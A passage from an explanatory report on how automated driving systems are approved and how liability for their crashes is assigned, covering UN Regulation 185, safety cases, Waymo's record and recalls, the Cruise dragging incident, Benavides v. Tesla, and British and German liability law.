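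The forum put much the same technical content into two legal instruments (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

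Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

### What a maker must supply

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by a law firm, describes the main requirements. The maker must have or provide:

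- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until after the cars are in use, with regular internal and external audits;
- a description of the operating conditions, including roads, speeds, weather and light;
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with evidence that the simulator can be trusted;
- a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in those conditions;
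- a process for monitoring cars in use, investigating safety problems and reporting them to the authority;
- a recorder in each car that stores safety data in a standard format.

The authority reviews all this and may demand demonstrations or further tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let the authority choose tests at the edge of the system's operating conditions or outside them. If the system helps cause a collision during testing, the maker would have to analyse the root cause and show that it had fixed the problem before approval. Under the guidance, makers should also avoid testing only with engineers, which was a weakness of Tesla's European evidence.

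The rules on driving itself contain no numbers. The car's behaviour must not cause a collision, the system must detect and respond to whatever matters for driving, and it must try to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid. Levy and Perl complained that the EU's AI Act requires accuracy without giving an acceptable failure rate, and these rules don't give one either.

### The competent and careful driver

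The regulations require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, instead of setting a failure rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a general comparison whose application each maker must explain. A maker may compare the system with a model of a human driver, judge its behaviour or use several methods, and the guidance does not recommend one approach over another.

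The choice can decide the result. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The model was designed for motorway situations, but suppose a maker applies it to a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The model driver covers 16 metres before braking and, even with full braking, hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. A system that took one second to react would outperform the model but still hit her at about 36 km/h.

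A careful driver might have seen children playing between parked cars and already slowed to 30 km/h. With the same reaction time, she would stop almost six metres short. The system therefore passes if the model of the human driver covers only reaction time, but fails if it also includes anticipation. An authority has to examine that model as closely as the test results.

### A small safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. The invented example below covers one danger, a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian.

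| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Main claim:** in one city district, at up to 50 km/h and without snow, the car hits pedestrians no more often than a competent and careful driver would | The five claims below |
| 1. The car stays within those conditions | Map limits; track tests in which it stops safely when snow begins |
| 2. It detects pedestrians in time to brake | No misses in 30,000 independent real encounters or 3 million simulated ones |
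| 3. After detecting a pedestrian, it brakes hard enough | Stopping distances measured at several speeds on wet and dry roads |
| 4. If a part fails, it stops safely | Track tests in which engineers disconnect sensors and computers |
| 5. The maker finds and corrects errors after launch | Incident records, audits and tests of software updates |

The evidence for claim 3 extends to speeds that nobody tested, because engineers understand how brakes work. **The network's opacity leaves a gap in claim 2, between the pedestrians it detected in tests and those it will meet on the road.**

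By the 3/n rule, 30,000 encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A fleet with 50,000 such encounters a day could miss five pedestrians daily. The simulated encounters would lower the limit to one in a million, or one miss every 20 days, but only if the network responds to simulated pedestrians as it does to real ones. The maker can recreate the real encounters in the simulator and compare the results. If the detector were a readable program, engineers could also list the visual features it used and check that the simulator reproduced them. Nobody has such a list for an opaque network, so even if the results match, they may not match for a person in an unusual costume or partly hidden by a pushchair.

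The maker could narrow the gap with a second detector, such as a laser sensor that triggers the brakes for any solid object ahead. If it missed one pedestrian in 1,000, and its misses were unrelated to the network's, both would miss only one in 10 million. But both may miss the same person, for instance someone lying close to the car. The safety case would need evidence from many difficult encounters that the two fail independently.

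### Fewer fixed tests

At a meeting in March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A fixed test suits a part with a narrow job, such as a headlamp, but a driving system has to deal with combinations of circumstances. If a street scene has ten features that matter, such as weather and the pedestrian's speed, and each can take five values, there are nearly 10 million combinations. An authority could test only a tiny fraction of them, and developers could train for any fixed selection, as Stanovsky and colleagues warned. When the EU wrote its own rules for fully automated vehicles, it gave complexity as a reason to supplement tests with the maker's documentation,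 according to a recital published on EUR-Lex.

A safety case also lets makers use different sensors and software, and lets countries with different legal systems share a framework. But judgments of safety cases are less consistent than physical tests, because two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same argument, whereas two laboratories should measure the same stopping distance. China plans more detailed provisions in its national version, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

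### Auditing the paperwork

Critics of safety cases worry that authorities will check whether the documents exist and are well organised without finding out whether the car is safe. Some of the guidance supports this worry. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would delete a statement that makers should actively develop staff competence through structured training, and would have authorities focus instead on the "existence and maintenance" of training plans. Another would replace "effective" communication channels with the "existence" of channels. An auditor can quickly confirm that a training plan exists, but this shows little about whether the engineers would recognise a dangerous gap in their pedestrian data.

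In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had been a paperwork exercise by people who assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the design faults behind the fire. Engineers could have found those faults by inspecting the aircraft. People writing a safety case for a neural network can't inspect it in that way, so they could more easily mistake a good record for proof of safety.

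The objection is weaker if the authority does its own testing, as RDW did with Tesla's system. The UN rules allow this but don't specify how much testing an authority must do, and other countries then rely on that authority's judgement. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those receiving another country's approval, the British representative said it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

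Monitoring can also expose a weak safety case. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the "true test" would come from operational experience. Authorities can also look for warning signs before crashes happen. The European Commission tested two possible signs on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.83, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). However, the recordings were of human drivers. A driverless car's network may fail to detect a pedestrian without the car first following another vehicle too closely.

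The drafters have not yet dealt with opacity directly. In October Japan proposed studying "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It listed as problems their black-box nature and the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and of finding the cause of an accident. The last problem matters for the draft guidance because a maker may be able to retrain such a model until it avoids a collision that occurred in testing, without learning why the collision happened.

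The Netherlands has proposed another management system, this time for AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it would cover data, training, testing and updates, and would require neither AI tests for individual products nor new approvals for updated models. Makers could release improvements faster, but authorities would rely even more on company procedures. A new UN working group meets in The Hague from 7 December and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

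### The United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards tests whether a computer can drive. Federal law allows a company to fit an automated driving system to a car that meets these standards and start carrying passengers. Some states add requirements. California, for example, requires permits.

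The United States supported the global template, but turning it into an American standard would be difficult. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so that makers know in advance what will pass, but a safety case depends on a reviewer's judgement. Under the international agreement, the United States is expected to begin a domestic process or explain in writing why it can't use the template, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the template's text into its regulations.

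US federal oversight is stronger after deployment. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* says that Europe, which has no such agency, is "driving blind" by comparison. Europe examines more before sale, while the United States is better equipped to learn from crashes.

In 2026 the Trump administration began work on rules for how driverless cars behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). Its other plans mostly remove obstacles. NHTSA's head said the agency would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering-wheel requirement for driverless cars (Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026)), and the Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement (Law360's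 *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). These changes make sense for a car that nobody drives, but they don't test the system that replaces the driver.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The public can comment until the end of July 2027. In Congress, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. It does not appear to have become law.

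### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has built up a strong record without a federal driving test. The most detailed published comparison is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company. They compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human drivers' police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas. They adjusted the human figures to reflect where Waymo drives most, and raised those for injuries because people don't report every crash.

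Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 39 to 99 percent, so the improvement was almost certainly real, but its size was uncertain. The cars also had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. By June 2025, after 96 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 91 percent for serious injuries and 80 percent for all injuries. Its latest figures, covering more than 270 million miles, also show large reductions.

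Outsiders can check much of this because NHTSA publishes the crash reports and Waymo releases its data. The human crash rate is less certain because it depends on estimates of unreported crashes. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so it is easier to beat than the UN's competent and careful driver. If careful drivers had half the average injury rate, an 80 percent reduction compared with the average would be a 60 percent reduction compared with them, which would still put Waymo well ahead. The totals also combine several versions of the software, and the 2025 study covered almost no motorway driving, so its results don't show how safe the cars are on motorways.

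### Waymo's recalls

A fleet can have a good average safety record even when every car has the same specific fault. Waymo issued at least four software recalls between February 2024 and December 2025, and it could give some explanation of what went wrong each time.

The first recall came after two Waymo cars in Phoenix, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck as it was being towed at an odd angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow vehicle pointed in different directions. The second came after another Waymo car hit a utility pole. The company said its software had assigned the pole too low a damage score. A third recall addressed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

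Waymo could give these explanations because its software produces intermediate results, such as a predicted path for each nearby vehicle, which engineers can compare with what happened. The explanations identify which step failed, but not why training produced a network that made the wrong prediction. The company didn't need to know this to collect similar cases, change the software and test it again. A single end-to-end model might give engineers no intermediate results to examine.

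The school bus recall shows how a diagnosis that seems adequate can fail. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses at least 19 times. NHTSA opened an investigation and Waymo updated its software, but in November the district reported five more violations after the date Waymo said it had made the changes. In December the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles. Violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. That month NHTSA also began investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

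Waymo's cars were committing more than one violation a week, so the company would have needed over two weeks without any to be reasonably confident that an update had made a difference. When a system is opaque, an explanation of its error remains a hypothesis until the corrected system has faced the same situation many times.

Some failures lie outside the network. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Waymo said that its cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and that so many requests arrived at once that they piled up. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this. The UN drafters left remote assistance for their second phase of work, and the European Commission has proposed requiring recovery plans for failures that affect a whole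 fleet. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the power-cut failures and traffic jams on 4 July have brought public scrutiny in the city.

### What Cruise left out

Regulators can use crash reports only if companies tell them what happened. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

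Cruise could explain the second movement. Exponent, an engineering firm it hired, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. The software had also lost track of the woman. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

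The next day, Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the city. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff had meant to show officials the dragging in the video rather than describe it, and that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The California department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it obtained the full video ten days after the meeting.

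On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped all its operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reports, and separately to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

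The fines were small for a company of that size. California was able to take the cars off its roads within a day because it had issued a permit that it could suspend, whereas NHTSA had issued none. Under Regulation 185, an authority will have an approval to reconsider, but it will still depend heavily on the manufacturer's own reports. The European Commission is only now proposing an explicit link between the contents of those reports and a review of the approval.

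## Who pays after a crash

California suspended Cruise's permit, which took its cars off the state's roads but didn't compensate the woman one of them had dragged. Cruise settled with her privately, so no court ruled on what she would have had to prove. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, ended in a verdict. The case concerned a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, it was the first Autopilot case in which the victim was a third party.

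### The crash at Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a few miles from his home in Key Largo. Autopilot was steering his Model S, and its cruise control had limited the speed to 45 mph because he was not on a highway. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h), but the steering function stayed on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car drove straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

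The fullest public account of the crash is a pretrial ruling, the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert and recorded no cause. At 62 mph, the car travels 46 metres in that time, roughly the distance it needs to stop once the brakes are fully on.

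McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (300 metres) if he had been looking. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the night of the crash, it had already locked him out once, and he was one warning away from a second lockout.

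### The car's own records

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, needed the car's data to show what the car had detected. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a package of video and sensor records to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the data. Years later, a hacker working for the plaintiffs examined a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the upload. Tesla then located the package. It said it had made mistakes but had not deliberately hidden anything.

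The data showed what the software had detected and what the car did next, though not the software's reasoning. This gave the plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, a basis for arguing that an earlier warning would have prevented the crash. According to the owner's manual, the collision-warning system monitored up to 525 feet (160 metres) ahead. At 62 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 90 metres to stop. If the system had detected the Tahoe at its full range and sounded an alarm, McGee would have had time to stop.

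Before the trial, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had prevented the Florida Highway Patrol from obtaining the Autopilot data, and that this supported punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the jury should not have heard evidence about this alleged conduct, and asked for a new trial partly for that reason.

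A maker that holds the only copy of the data can make an opaque system even harder to challenge. If Tesla's copy had been lost, the plaintiffs could still have shown that McGee wasn't watching the road, but they would have had much less evidence that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him.

### The claims that reached the jury

The plaintiffs made four claims. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom sent two of them to the jury.

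| Claim | What the plaintiffs alleged | Ruling before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Tesla designed Autopilot without adequate safeguards against misuse | To the jury |
| Failure to warn | Tesla did not properly warn drivers about relying on Autopilot | To the jury |
| Manufacturing defect | A mistake in developing the AI might count as a manufacturing defect | Dismissed |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Tesla's statements misled McGee, and others were hurt as a result | Dismissed |

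Bloom's dismissal of the manufacturing claim matters for other opaque systems. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's software differed from what Tesla intended, but they asked her to hold off on dismissing the claim because the technology was so complex and new. She called the argument "specious" and said complexity did not relieve them of the burden of proof.

**Design.** Florida courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla's appeal, lists three safeguards the plaintiffs said were missing. They were a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane, and geofencing, which uses a car's location to stop a driver from switching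 on a system on unsuitable roads.

Tesla said in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already used geofencing to limit where its rival system, Super Cruise, could operate. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

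The plaintiffs could not explain why the car failed to brake. Their other main expert, the engineer Mary Cummings, could not tell whether the emergency braking had failed on its own or Autopilot had suppressed it, and the plaintiffs called the relationship between the two systems "opaque". The design claim survived anyway because the missing safeguards were enough to support it. A jury can understand why a car's self-steering should be disabled on the wrong kind of road without knowing how its network recognises a parked SUV.

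**Warnings.** Tesla argued that everyone knows driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that a jury could find this less obvious. McGee had testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The messages on the car's screen told him to pay attention but did not mention the risk of injury or death, so Bloom treated them as instructions, not warnings. The manual did mention that risk, but McGee hadn't read it. Under Florida law, not reading it would normally defeat the claim, but the claim survived because the plaintiffs argued that the manual was hard to reach through the car's touchscreen.

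**Marketing.** The misrepresentation claim failed because Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. Tesla's statements still helped show that the danger wasn't obvious. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

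**Causation.** Tesla said McGee alone had caused the crash. Florida law allows an injury to have more than one legal cause, as long as each was a substantial factor. Bloom found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had encouraged drivers, including McGee, to become complacent. But Cummings conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and she knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers using Autopilot reached for their phones more often than other drivers.

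### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent, and valued the losses at about $129 million. Florida defendants normally pay only their own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that: $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Reports that put the verdict at $329 million, such as Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, include McGee's share of the losses. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

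In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no decision appears to have followed.

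The Chamber argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that few cars then had the missing safeguards. It adds that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars brake for no reason and cause other collisions. It also says the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety feature, since a Model S without Autopilot would have needed none of these safeguards.

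The braking argument is reasonable. The argument about punishing innovation is weaker, because General Motors offered a similar feature with the limits Tesla left out. Tesla's best argument is probably causation. Geofencing would have switched off the steering function, but it would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator or dropping his phone. The jury had to infer that he would have kept his eyes on the road if he had known he was steering.

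Punitive damages, which in Florida require intentional misconduct or gross negligence, are also open to challenge. In *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court ruled them out in February 2025 because the system met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because the plaintiffs before her had evidence that Tesla knew about the danger and could have reduced it. WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which a legal foundation denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible.

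The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensation. If it were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, which is too high to reduce the award. A bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance makers stalled in Florida's Senate in March, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

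### Bathaee's argument about intent and causation

Seven years before the verdict, the lawyer Yavar Bathaee predicted in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that opaque AI would defeat much of the law on responsibility. He starts from the fact that many legal tests depend on what a person knew, planned or could have foreseen. Lawyers can question people and read their emails, but they can't do the same with a neural network.

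Legal tests of intent are the first to fail when an AI's decisions cannot be explained. Suppose a dominant software company lets an AI remove poorly performing features from its product, and the AI removes one that a competitor depends on. A court would ask whether the company had a legitimate reason or was trying to harm the competitor. If nobody can say why the AI chose that feature, the company can point to the AI's stated purpose and escape liability.

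Tests for causation fail in a similar way. American law generally limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Bathaee argues that if even an AI's creator can't foresee what it will do, no reasonable person could. Other tests require a link between the defendant's conduct and the injury. That link may be impossible to prove if nobody can tell what information determined the AI's output.

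The plaintiffs in *Benavides* avoided both problems by basing their case on what people did rather than on the network's intentions. The foreseeable danger was that drivers would stop paying attention, and Tesla had records of McGee doing so. For punitive damages, the plaintiffs relied on what the company knew and on its decision not to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

This result is consistent with part of Bathaee's argument. Bathaee treats AI under human supervision as the easier case, because a court can ask whether the supervisor was reasonable to rely on a system she did not understand. For AI that acts alone, Bathaee would make liability depend on how transparent the system was and how carefully its maker had tested, limited and monitored it. The jury in *Benavides* went further and held the maker partly responsible even though a human was supposed to be supervising.

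Bathaee also overstates how much a defendant must foresee. Courts usually require the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A company that sells a pedestrian detector knows the detector will sometimes miss a pedestrian, even if nobody can predict which one.

The same reply applies to Bathaee's case against strict liability. Bathaee thinks such liability makes sense only if makers can predict harm well enough to prevent it or insure against it. But an insurer mainly needs to know how often accidents happen and what they cost, and Waymo's insurance claims provide that kind of evidence. Bathaee is more persuasive about new companies, which have no such record and could face high premiums or find no insurer. Bathaee still accepts that strict liability may be appropriate in the most dangerous settings.

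### A driverless car and one unexplained error

The plaintiffs' strategy in *Benavides* would be much less useful in a different kind of crash. Suppose a robotaxi turns right in daylight and hits a cyclist. Its records show that it had tracked her for four seconds but predicted she would stop. The company had tested the car thoroughly, operated it within its approved conditions and never exaggerated its abilities. The company has no record of a similar error, and its engineers can't say why the network made this one.

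The cyclist can't argue that the car should have monitored its driver, because it had none. Geofencing would not have helped on a road where the car was allowed to drive, and warnings to the passenger would not have protected the cyclist. If the company's testing was careful, a negligence claim will be difficult, although she can try to show that a careful company would have tested more right turns across cyclists' paths.

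She could still claim a design defect. An ordinary consumer would probably expect a driverless car not to turn across the path of a cyclist it had detected. But a court that requires a safer alternative design may not accept a retrained network as one, because it might hit someone else. The company could also point to its fleet's record. A record as good as Waymo's would be a strong argument that the design is reasonable, even though the fleet still injures some people, including the cyclist.

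Many American courts also let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if the product failed in a way that normally happens only when something is wrong with it, and the evidence rules out other causes. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. The presumption would help the cyclist most if the crash was plainly abnormal, and less if she had swerved and a careful human driver might also have hit her.

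Even then, the cyclist would probably need an expert. ClickClaims' *Driver fails to back up claim that Tesla touchscreen defect caused accident* (2026) describes a driver who said a touchscreen fault had made her lose control of her Tesla. A federal court in New York dismissed her claim because she offered no expert testimony, which it considered necessary for complex vehicle software. If the cyclist's injuries cost her $50,000 and an expert analysis would cost $100,000, she might not find a lawyer willing to take even a strong case.

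Courts could make such claims easier by judging how the car drove. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have proposed holding a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. The cyclist could then show that a careful driver would have waited for her to pass, without having to identify a fault in the software.

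### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain decided who should pay before it allowed self-driving cars onto its roads. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who is injured. The victim does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The person in the driving seat can claim too, unless her negligence in letting the car drive itself was the sole cause of the accident.

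The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame. It can also refuse to pay policyholders who were injured because of software changes the policy prohibited, or because they failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety. After paying the victim, it can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The victim still has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. If a cyclist rode into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, a court would probably find that the car had not caused her injuries. But these are facts about what happened on the road, so a court can usually establish them from witnesses, video and the car's records without anyone having to explain the network.

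The 2018 rule covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving, and no vehicle had been recognised when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. That Act creates a system for approving them. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without a human watching it, which excludes driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

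Every approved vehicle has an **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity must have the money to meet its obligations. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives them false safety information or withholds information they require. These duties would have applied to a company that did not disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

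The Act also protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. The police can't prosecute her if the car speeds or drives dangerously while driving itself. She must still respond if the car signals her to take over, and she is responsible for its driving once the handover period ends. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the law treated McGee as the driver throughout. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead drivers into thinking they don't need to monitor it.

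Like air accident investigators, government inspectors will investigate some incidents to learn how to prevent others, not to assign blame. They can require companies to hand over evidence, so an investigation could establish that several cars had failed in the same way, even if each victim knew only about her own crash. The British government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Pilot taxi and bus services can run before then under separate permits.

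### Germany: the keeper and the technical supervisor

Germany already had a liability rule that suited driverless cars, so it did not need a new one. Since 1909, the keeper of a car has been liable for injuries that occur in its operation, even if nobody was careless. The keeper is the person or company that uses the car for their own purposes and pays its costs. For a private car this is usually the owner, and for a robotaxi it would normally be the operating company. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

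The keeper can escape liability by proving force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. A software error would not count because it comes from the car itself. As in Britain, a victim who was partly at fault may receive less. This rule limits compensation for deaths and injuries to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated system was driving. A victim who needs more must prove fault or a product defect.

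The person operating the car when it crashes generally can't use the rule that lets injured people claim from the keeper. If a driver lets an automated car drive itself on the motorway and it hits a barrier, passengers can claim from the keeper, but the driver probably has to claim from the manufacturer. She would be better off under British law, because the insurer would have to compensate her as well.

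In 2021 Germany allowed cars without a driver in approved areas. Each must have a **technical supervisor**, a person who can switch the car off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly but must respond when the car signals that it needs help. The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too. If the supervisor carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre, an injured person can also claim for that negligence, but doesn't need to, because the keeper is already liable.

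German law also requires a driverless car to store specified information about its operation when it is in an accident, and lets an injured person obtain the data she needs for her claim. The data may not show why the car turned unexpectedly, but they can show whether the system was driving and what it did.

### The same crash under three sets of rules

The table shows how these rules apply to the cyclist hit by the robotaxi if the crash happens after the British system is fully in force and she did nothing wrong.

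| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who she claims from | Usually the company that built or operates the car | The car's insurer | The keeper or its insurer |
| What she must prove, apart from her losses | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the crash | The car was driving itself and at least partly caused the crash | Her injury occurred in the car's operation |
| Need for a software expert | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
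| Main defence left to the other side | The design was reasonable and the company careful | The car did not cause the crash | Force majeure |
| Limit on compensation for injury | Varies by state; punitive damages are possible | None | €10 million per accident under the strict rule |

In Britain and Germany, the cyclist can recover her losses even if nobody learns why the network predicted that she would stop. In the United States, she could lose her case without that evidence, although a robotaxi company might well settle to avoid publicity.

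The victims of the Key Largo crash would also have had a simpler claim in Europe. In Britain, they could have sued McGee for negligence, which he had practically admitted, and his compulsory insurance would have covered their injuries without limit. In Germany, his insurer would have had to pay once they showed his car had hit them. Florida did not require most drivers to insure against injuring other people, which made a claim against Tesla more important.

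But neither European claim would have required a jury to examine Autopilot's design, and punitive damages on the scale of $200 million are not available in either country. The American lawsuit revealed Tesla's crash data and its response to earlier safety recommendations. In Britain, the new inspectors would do most of the work of uncovering such evidence.

Naming the payer in advance also leaves open who bears the final cost. If a British insurer pays the cyclist £300,000 and then claims against the manufacturer, it has to prove a defect, which is as hard as it would have been for her. (The EU's new product liability rules should make this easier in Germany.) But the insurer can afford experts, and if it has paid 40 claims involving right turns by the same model, it can show a pattern that no single victim could see. If it still can't prove a defect, it will pass the cost on through higher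 premiums. These will put pressure on the manufacturer if insurers charge more for models that crash more often, or if the manufacturer insures its own fleet. Otherwise, owners of safer cars will help pay for crashes involving less safe ones.

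## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

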